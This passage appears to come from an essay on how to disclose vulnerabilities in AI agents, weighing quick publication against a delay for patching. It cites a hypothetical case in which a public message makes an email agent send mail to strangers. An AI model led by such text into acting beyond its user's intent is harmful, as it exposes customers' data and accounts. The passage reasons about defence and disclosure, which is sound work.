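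Publishing failures carries a risk. Attackers who read a notice that the agent can be made to send mail to strangers learn which agent to try and what to aim for. They then need only a subscription and some patience to find the attack, whereas they would need a laboratory to exploit a similar notice about a chip. Withholding the text of an attack on an agent therefore protects customers for a shorter time than withholding the details of an attack on hardware.

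Owners of a vulnerable chip can often do little except replace it, whereas an agent's customers can switch off a permission within minutes of reading the notice. Publishing quickly is easy to justify for the email agent because the researcher had already made the text public. If she had reported it privately, the certification body might reasonably have given the developer a few days to make approval compulsory for everyone before announcing anything. It should not wait for a retrained model, because retraining could take months and the next person to find the message might not report it.
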